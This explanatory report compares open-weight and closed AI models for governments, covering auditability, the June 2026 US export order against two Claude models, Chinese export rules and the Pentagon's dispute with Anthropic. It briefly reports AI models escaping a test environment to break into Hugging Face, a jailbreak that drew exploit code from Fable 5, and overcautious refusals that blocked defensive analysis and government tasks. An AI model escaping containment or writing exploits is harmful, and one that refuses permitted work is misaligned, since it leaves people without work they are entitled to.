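# Open-weight or closed AI models for government: what a state can inspect and what a vendor can guarantee

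## What a government gets with open weights and with a closed model

Governments use large AI models to draft and translate documents, write software, search records and analyse intelligence. They can use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, or pay for a closed model, which the developer keeps private and usually offers over a network. The choice affects who can examine the model, change it or switch it off, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. Ministries, armies and security agencies faced this decision repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and they did not all choose the same kind of model.

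### Weights and source code

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The developer's software repeatedly has the model predict enormous amounts of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. When a user types a request, the software turns the text into lists of numbers and combines them with the weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the component that defines a model's behaviour. Amazon Ergo, which the AI researcher Raschka ranks first among US open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has about 1.1 trillion weights, which fill more than a terabyte even at one byte each.

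Programmers write source code for others to read, so a reviewer can search it for the line that sends a file to an outside server and work out what will happen when that line runs. A model's weights are numbers set by training, and no single one stands for a rule such as "decline requests for malware". Any one behaviour usually depends on many numbers that also affect other behaviours. Someone who holds the weights therefore learns about the model mainly by experiment. They can run it on chosen inputs, record its internal activity, and change some of the numbers to see the effect. A customer of a closed model normally can't do most of this. But these experiments reveal much less than reading source code does, and researchers who search weights for hidden behaviour do not reliably find it.

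Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models withhold. Calling these models "open source", as people often do, therefore overstates what users get. Fully open models, which come with both the data and the code, are rarer, and some are publicly funded.

### Who has the weights, and who runs the model

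Whether a model's weights are public is a separate question from who operates it, meaning whose servers it runs on and whose staff can update, monitor or stop it. People arguing about open and closed models tend to confuse the two questions. The answers vary independently, so there are four combinations.

The most familiar arrangement is a closed model that its vendor operates, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The customer sends requests and receives answers. Access lasts as long as the vendor and its government permit it. In June 2026, a US export order led to the shutdown of two Claude models. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) examines that order.

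A closed model can also run on a state's own machines. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that researchers from the US nuclear weapons laboratories share. According to a Vox report that van der Weij quotes, an OpenAI representative had brought the weights there in locked metal briefcases with armed security. The laboratory's announcement mentions no right for its scientists to study or alter the weights.

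Google sells a more standardised version, which lets customers install its Gemini models on their own premises. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies among the early users. One edition is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to Google. In *Sovereign Cloud*, Google Cloud promises that customers can run this edition indefinitely and that Google cannot shut it down remotely.

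A government can run a closed model on its own premises and still be unable to inspect it. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a sealed Gemini server supplied by the cloud company Cirrascale, based on an interview with its chief executive, Dave Driggers. The customer can't extract or inspect the weights, which are held only in working memory and disappear when the power goes off. Tampering shuts the machine down and marks it, and it must then go back to a supplier. New versions arrive over a brief private connection or, for customers that never connect, on a replacement server. Before signing a contract, a state would want to know how the model is restored after a power cut and whether Google is involved.

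*Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) describes a halfway arrangement, Google's plan to put Gemini on a cloud that local partners operate in Europe and elsewhere. The partners could block updates and keep the system running for up to 12 months after losing all contact with Google. Google has not given a launch date.

Open-weight models are often rented. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, users had to go through Moonshot's own service, which Willison (2026) used that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, after which other companies could host the same model. Having other hosts helps when one operator fails or runs out of capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for an earlier model, Kimi K3, three days after unveiling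 it because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Test data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, include separate entries for DeepSeek-V3.2 on its Chinese developer's service and on Fireworks, an American host. A government that rents this way can change hosts without changing models, but its requests still go to someone else's servers.

The last combination is self-hosting an open-weight model. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of such models, used one in July 2026 to analyse a break-in to its systems by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. The company first tried two Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). It then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2,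 from the Chinese company Z.ai. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that the sensitive data stayed on Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

| Arrangement | Can the state examine the weights? | Who else can stop the service? | Who supplies fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, vendor operates | No | The vendor, its cloud partner or their governments | The vendor, for every customer at once |
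| Closed, on the state's servers | Only if the vendor agrees | Nobody remotely, if air-gapped; the hardware may lock itself | The vendor, when the state lets a new version in |
| Open-weight, rented | Yes, on a separate copy | The host, but the state can move to another | The host, or the developer's next release |
| Open-weight, self-hosted | Yes | Nobody remotely, if the state controls the servers | The state or its contractor, sometimes using a new release |

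### What outsiders can audit

Auditability is how far someone other than the developer can examine a model and check claims about it. It depends on which materials are available to examine, and the weights are only one of them.

Anyone with access can test a model's outputs, closed or open. With hosted access the vendor sets the terms: it may limit the number of requests, it may see the test questions, and it can change the model afterwards. A tester with a private copy escapes all three. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that testers can attack an open-weight model with the same public tools a real attacker would use, and that some research into a model's internal workings needs the weights themselves. (Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, but it is frank about their risks.)

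Most open-weight developers withhold their training data, so a state that has the weights may still not know which texts shaped the model's account of a border dispute. The weights also don't show who could have tampered with the training run, which tests the model failed before release, or how well the company guards its systems. To find that out, an auditor needs documents, interviews and access to the company, whether its models are open or closed.

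Brookings's claim that open systems are easier to evaluate therefore holds for outputs and weights but is much weaker for the rest. Brookings also claims that only a closed model's own developer examines its inner workings, but this describes common practice more than a technical limit. Independent testing can also be compatible with secrecy. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behind a cryptographic barrier designed to keep both the test questions and the weights confidential. The test covered one small model, and the method examines behaviour without opening the weights to study, but it removes one common excuse for refusing outside tests.

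### Where assurance comes from

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave as stated, with someone answerable if it does not. A government can get it from its own tests, the vendor's tests, contract terms, outside audits and monitoring while the model is in use. Each of these is available, at least to some extent, with both open-weight and closed models.

A government can test a model more deeply when it has the weights, but if it fine-tunes the model, for example by training it further on a ministry's files, it has to redo much of the developer's safety testing. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the damage. The quality of developers' own tests varies for both open and closed models. In 2025 Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against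 its own safety framework, though anyone with the weights can run the missing tests.

A closed vendor has the advantage in contracts because it can commit to uptime, security, notice of changes and paying damages. Standard open licences such as MIT and Apache disclaim warranties. A contractor can sell similar commitments for an open-weight model, though it will more readily vouch for its own service than for what another company trained into the weights. Outside auditors can examine both kinds of model, but they need the vendor's cooperation at every step when the model is closed.

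The job of monitoring a model falls to whoever runs it. A vendor that runs its own model can watch for abuse across all its customers and fix a fault once for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how others use it after release, and Tse and colleagues note that its fixes work only where users choose to install them. The vendor of a closed model cannot see how it is used on an air-gapped network either, so a state that runs Gemini this way must monitor it without the vendor's help or access to the weights.

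### The tradeoff

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy, including a government, can examine, keep and alter the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw, monitor or repair those copies. If the weights stay secret and the vendor also runs the model, the vendor holds all of these powers and can make promises about the service that it is able to keep. With a closed model, the government must take on trust whatever the vendor won't let it check.

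Some differences between open and closed models are unavoidable. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) treats this loss of control as a plain consequence of publication. It protects a ministry's copy from a foreign order, but it also puts a criminal's copy out of the developer's reach. No developer can vouch in advance for a model that others are free to alter, and a customer can't study weights it doesn't have.

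Many of the other differences between open and closed models come from current market practice. A developer can release open weights and also disclose its training data, and a company can insure and support the resulting model. Closed models can run outside the vendor's cloud, as on Venado. American Action Forum cites a study in which closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, but that reflects current pricing, and a government that self-hosts also pays for machines and staff. A vendor could even give one government the weights and a contractual right to study them, without releasing them publicly. The main obstacle is the vendor's fear of losing its most valuable asset, as the self-disabling Gemini server shows.

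### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the market and changes over time. Raschka measured it on December 3, 2026 by taking each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time, and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, using its own index and data that run to about May, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

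A government may well find a larger gap in practice than these figures suggest. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis covering 17 tests, put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Those figures are older than Raschka's, but the reason for the difference remains. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also judges closed models more robust and generally useful than open ones with similar scores. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the laboratories have not released.

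It is not clear that the gap is shrinking. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected public comments for its report *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. One commenter put the lag at about a year and a half, another at six months to a year, and several thought it was shrinking. But on Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release that July, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. The methods differ too much to combine the commenters' estimates with Raschka's into one trend.

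A three-month lag hardly matters for summarising letters or translating forms; many public tenders take longer. It matters more in work such as finding software flaws, where an opponent may have the newer model. The lag also depends on which suppliers a government will accept. A government that rules out Chinese models is about six months behind the closed frontier, by Raschka's count, and some may do the same. American Action Forum reports that the Trump administration has considered measures against Chinese open models, amid speculation about an order that could limit federal agencies' use of open-source tools.

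## The US order that switched off two Claude models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide, and the controls lasted 18 days. The episode is the best evidence so far of how quickly a government can lose access to a model that someone else runs, but it supports open weights less strongly than many people thought at the time.

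### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

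Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12. The company now needed a licence before it could give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches.

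Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Every other Claude model stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. A company's tests of its own fault deserve some caution, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives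 and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down that designation in August.

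It made little difference to customers abroad who was right, because they had no warning and no say in the decision. One of them, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them.

### The return, and its price

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented, though Fable 5 stayed off. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to a list of named organisations and their foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

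Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. His letter records Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane quotes its final paragraph, in which the department keeps the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives nobody a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

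Anthropic described its commitments in more detail. It said it would give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. It would also set aside staff and computing power for joint research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. An interruption of this kind can therefore affect a model's behaviour as well as its availability, and a ministry that had tested Fable 5 in its first week would have had to test it again in July.

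Mythos 5 was slower to return for foreigners. Reuters reported on July 8 that it was still restricted to some trusted US organisations, although the export controls had ended a week earlier (AsiaOne, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its international partners.

### The legal route

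Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them for commercial items that also have military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally publishes a rule that names the controlled item, but it can act faster by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that particular transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that BIS has often sent such letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching specific Chinese buyers, and public rules have often followed.

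Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the 2018 Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk, but the licence requirement covered every foreign person in every country. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no precedent for a requirement that broad.

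They also doubt that using a model over a network is an export. When a foreign ministry uses Claude this way, the weights never leave the servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code, and the industry has relied on those opinions since. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power, though legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

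Whatever the law allows, the government can reasonably argue that an intelligence service that can ask a hosted model for working exploits gets much of the model's benefit without holding its weights. But this argument applies to any model that can produce the exploits. Two Democratic and two Republican House members raised this point on June 18 in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other models with the same capability, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted. They also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires.

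On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington to have the order set aside. The order had shut out some of its developers, Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit ended without a decision on whether Commerce had the power it used.

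BIS did issue a rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the licence applies to hardware that physically crosses borders, the rule doesn't rely on the theory in Lutnick's letter or show whether BIS accepts it.

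### How other governments reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said France would not buy these companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who also attended, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. The UK asked for an exemption, and Washington refused. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. DW reported all of this in *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

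Macron was threatening to take his business elsewhere, while the UK and India wanted to remain customers on better terms. The UK did not get an exemption in the first week, even though it is one of America's closest security partners and its own institute was testing the models at the time. Most other governments should therefore not count on getting one.

Clemens Fuest, who heads the German economic institute ifo, said a more basic problem is that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. A state that wants to stop renting American models needs machines to run the replacement, and many states do not have enough.

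### Would open weights have helped?

Some commentators concluded within days that the shutdown strengthened the case for open models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought cheaper Chinese models in particular stood to gain. Part of this is right, since Lutnick's letter could not have affected weights that a foreign ministry was already running on its own servers.

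But the ministry would have been running a weaker model, because no open-weight model matched Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic lists Kimi K2.7 among the less capable models it tested. Reuters described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as close to the leading American models, which implies it was still behind. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by Epoch AI's average of four months, the best of them in June were roughly where closed models had been in February. Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8, which many of them had presumably been using the week before. For 18 days they were worse off than they had been on June 11, but not obviously worse off than customers who had chosen open weights from the start.

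Fable 5 was also only three days old, having launched that Tuesday. Legion told the court that the model was integral to its platform and that the harm was "existential", which is hard to believe of such a new product. An order against a model that a tax office had used for two years would do far more damage, and nothing in the legal theory limits it to new releases. The theory could also cover a vendor's whole range, which would leave no Opus 4.8 to return to. A downloaded model would then be very useful, even if it was several months behind. The June episode is a better argument for keeping an open-weight model in reserve than for giving up closed ones.

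A reserve of this kind has to be on machines the state controls. If a foreign government rents an open-weight model from an American host, Lutnick's reasoning about remote access would apply to that service too, though the government could take the same model to a host elsewhere. Running it at home takes advanced chips, which US export law clearly covers. The November rule added licence requirements for sending them to Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. Chips already installed will keep working, but expanding or replacing them may need US approval.

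### Whether China will keep releasing weights

A state that relies on open weights also needs new releases to keep up. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and in the summer of 2026 it looked as if the Chinese government might cut off the supply.

China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both closed and open, according to the July report that AsiaOne carried. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

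The draft that two ministries published on October 16 is milder. China's catalogue of controlled technologies has two parts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies may not export anything in the first part, and they may export items in the second only under restrictions. The draft adds 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), a large language model can qualify if its training took 10²⁶ operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or if it ranks in the world's top ten in certain assessments, which the draft does not name. The ranking test could cover China's leading models whatever their size.

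The ministries exempted technology that is already public from the controls and simplified licensing for open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A requirement to register some transfers in advance took effect immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 to release models openly and license them for use abroad. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

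The feared ban had not come by the autumn, and Chinese developers kept releasing model weights. Under the draft, developers would still need a licence, even if officials grant it automatically for now, and Beijing could later make it harder to get. The ministries also proposed banning some exports outright, including core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public comments on the draft were due by November 15.

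The Chinese draft lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but controls the transfer of the underlying technology to servers abroad. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, restricted use itself. A state that relies on Chinese open weights may therefore one day be able to rent the newest model from a Chinese company but not download it, which is the kind of dependence it was trying to avoid.

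### What a closed vendor can promise

Continuity of access is a form of assurance that a customer can partly write into a contract. Spencer Fane notes that ordinary agreements typically give a bill credit for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, but don't provide for interruptions in between, such as the 18-day June suspension. The firm's advice is for commercial customers, but most of it would suit a ministry as well. The contract should cover government-ordered shutdowns separately from technical faults, and say how soon the vendor must move the customer to another model. As an interruption goes on, the customer should get lower fees, then help with migration, and finally a right to leave. The vendor should also declare any pending or threatened export action against it, and warn the customer if one begins. The parties should settle in advance whether a change that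 a government demands, such as a stricter classifier, counts as a material change to the service.

The migration duty is probably worth the most to a government, because a refund does not get casework done. Its value depends on the fallback model. Another model from the same vendor would have been enough in June, but an order against the whole company would have required one from a different vendor, ideally in a different country. Ministries can rehearse the switch on real tasks in advance.

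A vendor can also put the model on the customer's premises. Google promises that it cannot remotely shut down its air-gapped Gemini. This is stronger than a promise not to shut it down, because it doesn't depend on what the US government later orders Google to do. The customer would still need Google for new versions and replacement hardware, and an export order could stop both.

No contract can oblige a vendor to break the law of its own country. The US government is not a party to Anthropic's contracts with foreign ministries, and Anthropic would have risked prosecution by honouring one in defiance of Lutnick's letter. Legion pleaded a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), but it lost access along with everyone else. Only the US government could promise a foreign government continued access,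 such as through a standing exemption for allies. In June it turned the UK down, and when it did exempt a list of American organisations, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

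## The Pentagon's disputes over vendor limits on use

Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's closed model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk and took about seven months to move its work to other vendors' closed models. If the department had run an open-weight model on its own servers, it could have ignored most limits of this kind, but no outside company would have been in a position to object.

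### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts that neither side contests. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department saw no security risk in these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

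That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped all but two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained these in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave, a concern that a better model might resolve. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible kinds that existing law did not anticipate, so resolving that concern would require new legislation.

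On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to accept the term. He said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or else to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

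Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

### Limits by contract, training and monitoring

Hegseth's word "veto" suggests that Anthropic could stop a military operation. Whether a vendor can do that depends on how it imposes its limits. It can write them into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or monitor how the model is used and block uses it disapproves of. Anthropic does all three with the commercial version of Claude.

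Claude Gov had much weaker monitoring. According to Lin's order, its monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two disputed contractual exclusions and could not directly see what the department did with the model. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to profile Americans in bulk, the model's training might or might not have led it to refuse, and Anthropic would probably never have found out.

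Government users did run into refusals, but the best documented case involved the commercial model, which declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court later found more broadly that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Such refusals are a nuisance for an agency, but a vendor can fix them without changing the contract, and deleting a contract clause would not fix them.

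### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth's March 3 determination relied on two laws. Anthropic challenged his use of section 3252, a defence procurement statute, before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court hears such cases.

Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26, protecting it until she could decide the case. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

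The final rulings also went opposite ways. On August 27 Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, written after two of the three challenged actions. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already running in national security systems. In court, the government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic, which it based on the company's statements to the press.

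The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. The Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, but Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow.

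The majority's answer on backdoors matters most for the choice between open and closed models. Anthropic said it could not switch Claude off remotely. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the most detailed report of the opinion, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A sealed copy protects a customer from sudden changes, but the customer will eventually want the next version, and the vendor decides how that version behaves.

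This is true of every vendor, including those whose models replaced Claude. It also applies to a state that downloads open weights, because the developer trains the next release as it likes. But that state can test the new release for as long as it wants, retrain it, or keep the old one.

The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. She read the Act as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not at a contractor that openly enforces terms the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is hard to dismiss, because safeguards and contract terms are part of the assurance a closed vendor offers, and this ruling lets the government exclude a vendor because of them.

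Both rulings can stand because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

For now Claude remains barred from the department's systems, including contractors' work on them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The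 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling as well.

### Seven months to replace Claude

On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude in the meantime, and the military kept using it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a Wall Street Journal report from that month that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the department's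 chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to other models.

The 180 days ran out on September 2. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that Maven, an intelligence system from the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre carried as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

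Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He was defending his own policy and offered no test results. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so both remarks are weak evidence about the models themselves.

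Michael also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon responded by signing up more closed vendors. That works well for a customer that could offer four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, and several of them wanted the business. A small country's health ministry lacks that bargaining power and may not get six months to replace a model. The Pentagon chose its own removal date, and its supplier offered to help with the move. Foreign customers got no warning when the June export order cut off two Claude models.

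### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

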